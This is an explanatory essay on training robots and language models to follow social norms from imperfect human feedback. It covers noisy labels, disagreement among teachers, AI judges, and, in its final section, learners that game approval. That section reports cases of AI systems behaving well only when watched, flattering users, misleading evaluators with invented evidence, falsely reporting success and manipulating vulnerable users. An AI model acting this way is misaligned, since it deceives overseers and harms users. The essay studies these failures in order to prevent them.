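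P(action is right) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 80% and two give 94%. With C = 0.55, the learner needs 14 more "right" labels than "wrong" ones to reach 94%. A "right" and a "wrong" label cancel out, whatever the value of C.

Advise can also assume that the teacher has only one best action in mind, so praise for one action counts against the others. It then multiplies the result by the action probabilities the learner has derived from its task reward. Suppose the task reward alone would make the delivery robot push past 60% of the time, wait 30% and take the detour 10%. With C = 0.8, one "right" for waiting raises the probability of waiting to 63%, and a second raises it to 87%. A permissibility channel should use the first formula for each action separately, because waiting and the detour can both be allowed.

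Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They compared it with methods that turn each label into a reward. The table shows results for Pac-Man on a scale where 0 means no gain over a learner without feedback:

| Simulated teacher | Advise | Action Biasing | Reward Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always correctly | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
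| Labels half the actions, 80% correctly | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Labels every action, 55% correctly | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 |

Feedback from the teacher who was barely better than chance didn't help Advise, and it made the other two methods perform worse than they did with no feedback. With the middle teacher, Action Biasing did better than Advise in Pac-Man but worse in Frogger.

The researchers gave Advise the teacher's true consistency, which a designer would have to estimate. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 removed nearly all the benefit, while an estimate of 1.0 made learning faster. The researchers recommend the closest overestimate. For norms, an underestimate would be safer. In both games, the task reward could correct a mistaken label, but a delivery robot's task reward favours pushing past people. With an estimate close to 1, a single mistaken "right" after a shove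 could make the robot treat shoving as allowed.

### Estimating reliability while the robot learns

Rating the teacher's reliability with one number for the whole task also assumes it is the same in every situation. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz) gives the example of a teacher who doesn't understand how far a robot arm's joints can bend. This person's advice is good in most positions but repeatedly wrong near the joint limits.

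Their algorithm, REPaIR, estimates reliability separately for each situation and action. It records the best total reward from any attempt that included that action and that feedback, then rescales it so that the worst recorded total is 0 and the best is 1:

trust in praise = rescaled reward

trust in criticism = 1 − rescaled reward

REPaIR keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with very low trust and discards the rest. In a simulated sorting task, the researchers varied the share of situations with correct feedback from 0 to 100% in steps of 20. REPaIR generally matched or exceeded the performance expected of the original algorithms when the quality of the feedback is unknown. It did so at five of the six levels for two versions of TAMER and at all six for Advise.

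REPaIR checks feedback against a reward that must be correct, which makes it dangerous for teaching norms. If the robot's fastest delivery included a shove, the rescaled reward for shoving would be 1 and the trust in criticism would be 0, so the algorithm would turn a correct reprimand into praise. It could work safely only if the reward already included the norm, and then the robot would need less teaching.

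A designer can measure the manager's reliability, C, without any task reward by mixing clips with known answers into those the manager judges. If the manager judges 41 of 50 such clips correctly, the estimate of C is 0.82, with a margin of error of about 0.11. Griffith and colleagues suspect that a fixed value of C may not be enough for real people, so these checks should continue throughout training.

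### Asking again and filtering suspect labels

Another remedy is to collect several labels for the same clip and take the majority. If each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong when two or all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Taking the majority of three labels on a clip reduces the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, and a majority of five reduces it to 5.8%. But a model learns less from three labels on one clip than from one label on each of three clips. Each label has a useful signal of 0.6, so by the earlier measure three separately labeled clips are worth 3 × 0.6² = 1.08. The majority vote has a signal of 0.79, which is worth 0.63. Voting is therefore better suited to individual decisions with serious consequences, such as whether to remove an action from the robot's list of forbidden ones.

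The benefit also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose half of the 20% error rate comes from clips that everyone misjudges, perhaps because a pillar hides the colleague. A majority of three is then wrong 13% of the time and a majority of five 11%, and adding more votes can't bring the rate below 10%.

Filtering is meant to find wrong labels without asking anyone again. In CANDERE-COACH, Li and colleagues train a classifier on a small set of correct labels to predict the teacher's feedback. As new labels arrive, the program ranks them by how badly they fit the predictions. It keeps the best-fitting share, which is 60% if the designer believes that 40% of labels are wrong, and flips some of the worst-fitting ones. It then uses both groups to train the policy and update the classifier. The method relies on neural networks learning consistent patterns before they memorise exceptions.

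With limited feedback and up to 40% of labels wrong, this method learned three simulated tasks, including a moon landing, and clearly beat versions of Deep COACH that received the same amount of correct feedback. However, it requires a known error rate and assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong.

Filtering is risky when violations are rare. The first time the robot drives between two people who are talking, the manager's "not allowed" may contradict the classifier's predictions as much as a slip would, and flipping the label would turn the reprimand into approval. The tablet could instead show the manager the suspect label and ask for confirmation. If the program flags ten labels in a hundred, this requires ten extra answers, compared with 200 for collecting three labels per clip.

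### Asking fewer questions and starting from a better guess

Choosing questions well can reduce how many a teacher has to answer, which gives the teacher less chance to get tired. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing questions on the four-legged walking task. Asking about pairs on which the reward model was uncertain worked better than asking at random, while choosing pairs to cover as many different situations as possible did not. The Equal teacher declared more ties on the uncertain pairs, but the learner still improved more. A person who can't declare a tie would have to guess on those pairs, which is another reason to offer a "can't tell" option.

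The learner also needs less feedback if it starts with a reasonable guess. Cao and colleagues add a learned correction, r′, to a prior reward, r⁰, that the designer supplies before training:

r = r⁰ + r′

Comparisons train only the correction. In the button-pressing task, the researchers tried a prior they had written themselves, one written by GPT-5, and one learned from demonstrations:

| Starting point | Success with 10% of labels wrong | Success with 15% of labels wrong |
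|---|---|---|
| No prior reward | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Written by the researchers | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Written by GPT-5 | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The first two kinds of prior also helped when feedback was scarce. With a tenth of the usual number of comparisons, their success rates stayed at 85% or higher, while the success rate of a standard method without a prior fell below 60%.

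For the delivery robot, the prior could be a written rule, such as "people coming out go first", with feedback supplying the exceptions. The robot might still learn the right behavior if the rule were bad. When Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of a useful prior, the learner still reached 100% success because it learned from the comparisons to do the opposite. But the learner needs mostly correct labels to overcome a bad rule, so the manager should still check the rule first.

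### Whether simulated mistakes resemble real ones

Most of these results come from simulated teachers, which let researchers change one fault at a time and repeat the experiment exactly. Later work often makes the same assumptions. For example, *RIME* (2024), a method for noisy comparisons, reuses B-Pref's Oracle, Equal, Myopic and Mistake teachers. If people's mistakes follow a different pattern, a method can do well on all of these tests and still fail in an office.

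Cederborg and colleagues compared real and simulated teachers directly. Their 26 volunteers and a program judged the same Pac-Man moves, and a learner then used each set of labels with the Advise formula. The volunteers gave no feedback on 30% of moves, and the researchers assumed that only 70% of their labels were correct. The table gives the learner's average score over 1,000 games on each of two boards:

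| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program that knew one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers | 462 | 413 |

The program criticised every move that differed from its own strategy, including good ones, while people accepted several ways of winning. Many simulated teachers judge as the program did, so they may count a reasonable human answer as an error. For norms, this would mean marking the detour as wrong only because waiting is better.

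Real mistakes can also be harder to handle than simulated ones. Cederborg and colleagues note that a person who misjudges a move once may be more likely to misjudge the same move again. The calculations for extra labels and majority votes assume this doesn't happen.

Cao and colleagues also tested their method with five volunteers, who answered 400 questions about a robot arm opening a window. The learner with a prior reward again improved faster than the one without. But the screen showed each clip's total reward as a guide, so the volunteers probably made fewer mistakes than people judging without a score, as they would have to when judging manners.

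A designer can check for repeated mistakes by having the manager judge the same 50 clips with known correct answers twice, a few days apart. If the manager is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the two sets of answers should agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of clips. Agreement of 95% with the same accuracy would mean that most of the errors recur. More labels from the same manager would not correct these errors, so the designer should look for a cause, such as a camera angle that hides the cup in a colleague's hand.

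## Handling teachers who disagree about the norm

When two teachers keep judging the same clip differently, neither may have made a mistake. One thinks it's acceptable for the delivery robot to push past people in a doorway, and the other doesn't. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), a paper about labelled text, calls plausible differences like this "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. The robot still has to do one thing at the door, so it can't follow both teachers.

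More labels help average out teachers' slips, but they don't resolve disagreement among them. If 60% of a large company would allow pushing, a poll of 100 people measures that share to within about 10 percentage points and a poll of 10,000 to within about 1 point, but the company is just as divided after either poll.

### Telling disagreement from error

A designer can distinguish real disagreement between teachers from random error by asking each person the same question again some days later. Suppose 60% of answers favour one action. If every person had the same 60% chance of favouring it each time, two answers from the same person would match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If people instead held firm views and slipped one time in ten, their answers would match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

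Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran this kind of test on a harder question. They asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated six cases over ten sessions in two weeks. In their second study, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. The most divisive case split the answers 53% to 47%, yet on average each person gave their most common answer 86% of the time. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on that measure. Much of the split therefore came from people who consistently disagreed with each other.

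Some people did waver, but carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason. For that case, they spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the rest. They also wavered more when the two patients came out nearly equal on the features they cared about.

Having people review their judgments can remove some apparent disagreement. The annotators of *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) rated how subjective texts were, and their first scores for a subset of 250 hardly agreed. When two of them rated the subset again, their scores had a correlation of 0.68. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators explained their labels, then checked their own explanations and one another's. Some apparent differences of opinion turned out to be errors, but others were real. At the office, the manager could ask for a reason along with the second answer.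 "I didn't see the cup" would suggest a mistake, while "she should have stepped aside" would suggest an opinion about the norm.

When a teacher changes an answer, the change may be systematic rather than noise. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compares one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places both times but named the parts differently, and the new names were shifted by one step in a regular sequence. Because the study had only one reader, it shows that such drift can happen but not how common it is.

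The designer should also check whether the same people agree with each other on other questions. If those who object to pushing also object to the robot cutting through meetings, and still do a week later, they probably share a view of the norm. The groups may also differ in their circumstances. For example, most of the people who allow pushing may wait for parcels at their desks, while most of those who object carry coffee through the corridor.

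### What a single reward model does with the split

Suppose that 60 employees each gain 1 unit if the robot pushes instead of waiting, and 40 each lose 3. Everyone compares the two actions and answers without slips. If the designer pools the answers and fits one reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, the model has to give pushing a 60% chance of winning:

r(push) − r(wait) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

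The robot therefore learns to push. But the employees' total welfare changes by

60 × 1 − 40 × 3 = −60

If the 40 objectors lost only 0.1 each, the total would rise by 56, and the comparisons would be the same. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that methods designed for diverse preferences generally treat everyone's preferences as equally strong.

It would help if people made more mistakes when they had only a slight preference between the options. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, for example, the 60 who favor pushing would choose it 73% of the time and the 40 who oppose it only 5%, so pushing would win just 46% of comparisons. But a designer can't rely on people's mistakes to reveal how much they care.

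Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. Here, the hidden context is the teacher's group. They prove that a model trained on pooled comparisons ranks actions by their Borda count, which is an action's average chance of beating the alternatives.

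This can give odd results with more than two actions. Suppose the 60 rank pushing first, waiting second and the detour last, while the 40 rank waiting first, the detour second and pushing last. Pushing beats each alternative 60% of the time, so it averages 0.6. Waiting beats pushing 40% of the time and the detour every time, so it averages 0.7. The model now ranks waiting first, although 60% of teachers still prefer pushing to waiting. The 60 could reverse this by pretending to prefer the detour to waiting, which would lower waiting's average to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda count can give teachers an incentive to misreport their preferences.

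They also prove that no algorithm can always recover average welfare from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Pooled comparisons rank actions by average welfare when hidden context makes people's valuations vary in the same way for every action. This condition fits many accidental mistakes, but not an action that one group likes slightly and another strongly dislikes.

### Ways to combine conflicting judgements

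**Majority rule** requires little from the teachers, and none of them can gain influence by exaggerating. It also fits the assumption behind ethics shaping, that what most people do is usually right. The main objection is that the same minority can lose every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

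**Averaging** accounts for how strongly each teacher feels, and in the door example it makes the robot wait. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes conditions under which the best single policy is the one with the highest average reward across types of user. Finding that policy may require knowing who gave which label, so the designer should store the teacher's identity with every answer. Averaging also needs ratings on a scale that everyone uses the same way. A colleague who claims to lose 300 units from each shove would outweigh the rest of the office, and the designer can't easily tell whether the claim is sincere.

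**A model for each group** avoids the need for a compromise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys methods that train a separate reward model for each segment of the population, or even for each person. One person rarely gives enough labels to train a model, so these methods use a handful of choices to estimate how that person differs from others. This works for a chatbot, which can answer two users differently, but not for a robot at a doorway, where the same action affects both the person waiting for the parcel and the person with the coffee. The office could still set different norms for different places, such as letting the robot push in when it is in an empty loading bay but not on the office floor.

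**Keeping the full spread of views** means predicting a range of scores for each action instead of a single one. At the door, pushing would have a 60% chance of +1 and a 40% chance of −3, and a cautious robot that looked at the worst tenth of outcomes would wait. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on language-model data in which some labels rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A model that predicted a spread and judged each answer by its lowest percentile did so 13.4% of the time, and was almost as accurate at judging helpfulness (66.2% against 68.2%). The improvement came from using the lowest percentile, since the same model without it scored the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time. But this rule lets a tiny minority veto an action, so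 if a few people strongly object to each available action, the robot has no good choice left.

**Voting among moral views** gives influence to principles instead of people. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, assign each moral theory a credence, which is the designer's degree of belief in it or could come from a survey. Adding up the theories' scores directly would favour whichever theory happens to use larger numbers. Variance voting therefore rescales each theory's scores to have the same spread before weighting them by credence:

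vote for a = Σ credence × (score of a − average score) / standard deviation

The table applies this to a single decision at the door, giving equal credence to a view that values speed and a view that values not disturbing people. The courtesy scores are illustrative.

| Action | Speed score | Courtesy score | Speed, rescaled | Courtesy, rescaled | Combined vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push past | 10 | 0 | 1.28 | −1.39 | −0.06 |
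| Wait | 6 | 8 | −0.12 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Take a detour | 3 | 10 | −1.16 | 0.93 | −0.12 |

Waiting wins although neither view ranks it first. Under Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, Nash voting, each theory has a limited number of votes, which are cast tactically. In a single decision, all the votes of the view with slightly more credence would go to its top-ranked action, so the robot would push or take the detour but never wait. Nash voting also failed to compromise in simulated trolley problems, where an agent must choose whom a runaway trolley hits. Variance voting found the compromise there, but its choice between two actions changed when the researchers added a "doomsday" action that neither theory favoured, because that action increased the spread of one theory's scores more than the other's. Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend one method over the other, and they tested both only in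 tiny simulations with hand-written moral scores.

**Asking the people affected** changes who votes instead of how the votes are combined. The 40 employees in the corridor are the ones who would get shoved, so the office might give their answers more weight or ask them first. But they can also be self-interested, and someone still has to decide who counts as affected.

### How much the choice of teachers matters

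For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rate the answers. They then drew small groups from the US sample, let each group's ratings pick a model, and calculated how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of men tended to pick models that suited the whole population less well than mixed groups did. Groups of 100 white people did well by the population average, but their choices were worse for people who weren't white, which shows that an average can hide harm to a minority. No model was the favourite more than 45% of the time, even when people saw only four at once.

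Rankings also varied by region. Compared with their overall rankings, the model mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa, and llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. But a separate norm for each country would not resolve the disagreement, because people within a country differ so much. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In every country, people's choices of chatbot answers ranged widely between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression.

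The survey also showed how a dataset can miss disagreement. The researchers had selected most of its answers by hand to cover a range of values. When language models wrote sets of four answers in the usual way, 60 to 80% of the sets had no answer expressing traditional values, or none expressing security, so a teacher who wanted such an answer couldn't choose it. Asking one model to write four answers with "diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons, including more than 2,500 prompts that at least ten people judged. The office manager should likewise show staff clips of the robot pushing, waiting and taking the detour, because they will appear to agree if every clip shows a polite robot.

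*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turns answers from an existing survey of values in 92 countries into about 500,000 synthetic comparisons, so far for 20 countries. Training on them reduced a model's error in matching a country's values by up to 27.7%. This is cheaper than recruiting teachers, but a program wrote the scenarios, and a person's survey answer about tradition may not predict how they react to a particular reply. None of these datasets covers conduct in a corridor, so although they show that views differ, they don't show how people in an office would split over a robot's behavior.

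Some disputes are about when a norm applies. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed the PRISM participants' written comments and found that some wanted human-like models and safety guardrails while others rejected both. Participants also often distinguished between what a model should do "by default" and what it should do "if requested", which people can't express by choosing between two answers. Colleagues who disagree about pushing may likewise agree that the robot can ask to pass when it carries urgent medicine.

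### Settling disputes in writing first

The office could agree on such conditions before anyone labels a clip. Its rule might read: "People coming out go first. The robot may ask to pass if it carries medicine. It never touches anyone." Teachers would then judge whether the robot kept the rule instead of whether they liked what it did. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, serves the same purpose for language models. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that written rules give people something concrete to examine, question and improve. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way for the public to help write a model's principles.

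Writing the rules moves the disagreement to the drafting stage, where the drafters can still overrule a minority. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) had about 1,000 people rate and write criteria for good answers to contested questions. On universal basic income, some criteria asked for a clear stance and others for arguments on both sides. The researchers published the full, conflicting lists and a short version with up to four compatible criteria per question, which they say often reflects the dominant views. In a follow-up study, scores based on either version predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time, but matched the crowd's combined ordering about 75% of the time.

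Once the rules exist, an AI judge can apply them to far more cases than people could. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's procedure:

1. The judge receives the whole Model Spec, a conversation with the model's answer, and a short note on what compliance means in that case.
2. It gives a score from 1 to 7 with a written reason.
3. It repeats this five times, and the program takes the median. Scores of 6 or 7 count as compliant.

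To check the notes, people label sample answers as compliant or not, and the researchers compare these labels with the judge's verdicts. When a label and a verdict differ, a person checks whether the mistake is in the note, the judge's reading of it, or the label.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an AI judge agreed with people about 80% of the time. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked answers by their own preferences, and the judge ranked the same answers by OpenAI's Model Spec. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The agreement rate depends on both how well the Spec fits people's views and how the judge interprets it, and OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might interpret the same text differently.

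Detailed rules make judges more consistent. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave people and AI models long definitions of harmful content, one of them over 300 lines. For non-violent crime, three people disagreed about the user's intent in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three AI models. For harassment, the figures were close, at 43 for the people and 38 for the models. The people had often judged by intuition or put a conversation in a neighbouring category. When models from different companies disagree, Berlin and Swanda take it as a sign that the definition is incomplete, and a person approves a correction. They warn against using models from the same family, because these share biases that may lead them to agree.

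Consistent judgments are useful only if they still reflect what people notice. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, cautions that higher agreement can mean either less arbitrary variation or the loss of meaningful differences. An annotator who ignores the office rule because a shove looked cruel may have found a case that the people who wrote the rule forgot.

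AI judges also make systematic errors of their own:

- **Favouring their own kind.** *Who judges the judges?* (2026) cites a test on 2,245 job-seeker profiles in which models favoured applications written by a model from their own family, with a bias of 67 to 82%. In Guo and Wolfe's results, the highest compliance score, 89%, went to GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the judge. It may have earned the score, but a second judge from another company would make it more convincing.
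- **Rewarding appearance.** In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges preferred answers with headings and bullet points more strongly than human readers did. The human comparison used only two people and 30 pairs.
- **Applying rules too literally, or more faithfully.** Posner (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave language models legal cases from earlier experiments with human judges. Sympathy for a party, which was legally irrelevant, influenced the human judges but not the models. That is a virtue if the rule is good, and a fault if sympathy is what alerts a judge to a bad rule.
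- **Declining to commit.** *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that most mismatches with people may come from models answering "hard to say" instead of taking the opposite view. The models were also less certain on questions that divided the human annotators, so their hesitation can help identify disputed cases.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) adds that when an AI judge disagrees with people, the AI isn't always wrong, because human ratings have biases too. Taking the median of five scores from the same judge reduces random error but doesn't remove the judge's biases. The office should therefore use judges from different companies and send the clips they disagree about to a person.

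### When the teachers agree and are wrong

Suppose all 100 employees think the robot may push past the cleaners, and they give the same answer a week later. The written rule allows it, and every AI judge applies the rule correctly. The checks for disagreement would find nothing wrong. *Position* (2026) objects that training on human feedback assumes the raters are morally right, and it proposes a floor of non-negotiable standards that override preferences. At the door, that floor could include "never touch anyone", even if every employee voted against it.

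Deciding who sets the floor is difficult. *Position* concedes that its proposal rules out a vast range of things people want. OpenAI set aside some of the public's proposals after an internal review that considered risks the participants hadn't been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political manipulation. Such a review can stop a popular mistake, but it leaves the decision with the company. Kirk and colleagues also ask whether some feedback should count at all, such as feedback from people who want human-like chatbots despite evidence of harm.

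The office can first take the simpler step of asking the cleaners. If they object, the result is no longer unanimous, and the manager can find out how a shove affects the cleaners before choosing how to combine the answers.

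## Preventing the learner from pursuing approval instead of the norm

Asking the cleaners helps only if the manager can find out how the robot treats them. A learner trained on approval is rewarded for any behaviour that wins the teacher's approval, whether or not it follows the norm. In a positive reward cycle, which is a simple case, the learner collects praise without finishing the task. In other cases the learner pleases the teacher, hides a fault or changes how the teacher judges. More training doesn't average these errors out, and it can make them worse by giving the learner more chances to find what gets rewarded.

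### A robot that waits only when watched

Suppose the manager deducts 5 points for every shove they see, and the robot can tell when the manager is watching:

| Action | Manager watching | Nobody watching |
|---|---|---|
| Push past | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 |
| Wait | 6 | 6 |

The robot earns the most by waiting when the manager is watching and pushing when nobody is. If the manager watches half of the encounters, this policy earns an average of 8, compared with 6 for always waiting and 7.5 for always pushing. The robot pushes somebody in half of its encounters, but the manager's record shows perfect compliance.

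A robot that couldn't tell whether the manager was watching would always wait once the manager noticed more than 80% of shoves. This robot can tell, so it shoves in every unwatched encounter, even if the manager watches 99% of all encounters. A larger penalty doesn't help either, just as it didn't at the back door without a camera.

The robot can learn this by trial and error, without any concept of deceit, if one of its inputs goes along with punishment, such as the wireless signal of the manager's tablet. A separate permissibility filter can help if the designer leaves that input out of it, because the filter then treats watched and unwatched doorways alike. But the time of day or the location may give the same information. Language models can pick up similar cues. OpenAI reports on its alignment research site that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results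 of behavioural tests.

A learner can also avoid violating a norm by making it inapplicable. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls the gaming of norms "norm avoidance" and tests separately for cases where the learner creates the exception itself. If the office lets the robot ask people to move when it carries medicine, a robot that carries painkillers all day follows the rule but defeats its purpose.

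### Flattery

A learner can also earn approval by giving each teacher what that teacher likes, which researchers call sycophancy in language models. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants judged poems and arguments more favourably when the user claimed to like them. When a user questioned its answer and asked if it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who hesitantly suggested a wrong answer could lower an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%.

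To see whether human feedback was partly responsible, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, then measured which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors, but its effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

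The team then wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because each agreeable answer was the best of 4,096 attempts.

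Those assistants are now several generations old, and later work has changed the diagnosis. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They graded answers in three collections of human preferences and subtracted how often the preferred answer was the less agreeable one from how often it was the more agreeable one:

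| Collection | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreement is appropriate. The collections differ in the last column, which matters most for norms. Website visitors strongly favoured answers that endorsed a bad moral claim, while the five-country sample slightly favoured answers that didn't. A designer can therefore reduce flattery by choosing teachers and instructions carefully, though the teachers may not account for the whole gap because the collections also contain different questions and answers.

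Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the largest effect after training. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points when a matching profile of the user came just before the question. Long, generic text slightly lowered inappropriate agreement, so the extra length did not cause the rise.

An office robot that recognises the manager judging it could learn to give way to the manager and push past everyone else. The manager might sincerely report that the robot is always polite. The designer should keep the judge's identity out of the robot's inputs where possible, and have people judge the robot's encounters with others.

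### Results that look better than they are

Even a teacher who wants the truth can only reward what looks correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this on human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. They had noticed that reviewers mostly ran a few simple tests on programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests.

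People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 evaluators of the question-answering task had three minutes per answer, and the 10 students who checked programs had ten minutes each. They earned more for correct verdicts. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the verdicts:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
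|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent at least as much time on the later answers, so they hadn't become careless. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with invented or selective evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that reviewers wrote. When the researchers rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward was the main cause of the misleading output. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the exact rates may not hold for current models or reviewers with more time.

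Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse mathematically what happens when the teacher sees only part of the behaviour. The teacher forms a belief about the hidden part and scores the average of what might have happened. If G is the true value of an episode and G_obs is its value as it appears to the teacher, then

overestimate = G_obs − G, if this is positive

underestimate = G − G_obs, if this is positive

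Suppose the manager sees only how fast a parcel arrives. A fast delivery means either that the doorway was empty, which is worth 10, or that the robot shoved somebody, which the manager values at 0. If the manager thinks there is a 20% chance of a shove, a fast delivery looks worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is worth only 6, so the robot learns to shove, and the manager overvalues each shove by 8. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

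A more suspicious manager causes a different problem. If the manager thinks half of all fast deliveries involve a shove, a fast delivery looks worth only 5 points, while a slow one looks worth 6. The robot no longer pushes, but it also learns to stop at empty doorways, giving up 4 points of real value to avoid looking rude. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when a learner sacrifices real performance to make a better impression.

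A learner that perfectly maximises apparent value may still learn a policy that isn't truly the best. If the same events always look the same to the teacher, and the best policy doesn't look best to the teacher, the learned policy provably shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof doesn't predict how large either fault will be.

### Influence on the teacher

The learner may also affect what the teacher does and feels before giving a rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on the users' positive and negative ratings.

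In one setting, a booking tool failed and users gave bad ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users were undecided about a harmful activity, and those who went ahead felt good about it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. The researchers concede that the second setting is unrealistic, but it shows how a learner can raise its ratings by changing what the teacher does.

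In another experiment, Williams and colleagues set up conversations about personal problems in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with the other 98%. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Even a tester who read 50 conversations with randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of missing the vulnerable group.

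These experiments show that a small group of users can be enough to teach a model such behaviour when the model can recognise them. All the users were programs, so the results don't measure how often real ratings have this effect. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

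### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, some of these problems appeared in a product with real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that reached users on April 24 and 25. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

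The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how memory was used, and incorporated fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An illustrative calculation shows how separate tests can miss this. Suppose an honest answer scores 5 on the main signal and 1 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 3 and 4. If w is the weight on approval, flattery wins when

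3 + 4w > 5 + w, so w > 0.67

Two changes that each add 0.4 to the weight would pass if tested separately, because the learner still prefers honesty to flattery at 0.4. Together they raise the weight to 0.8, and the learner then prefers flattery.

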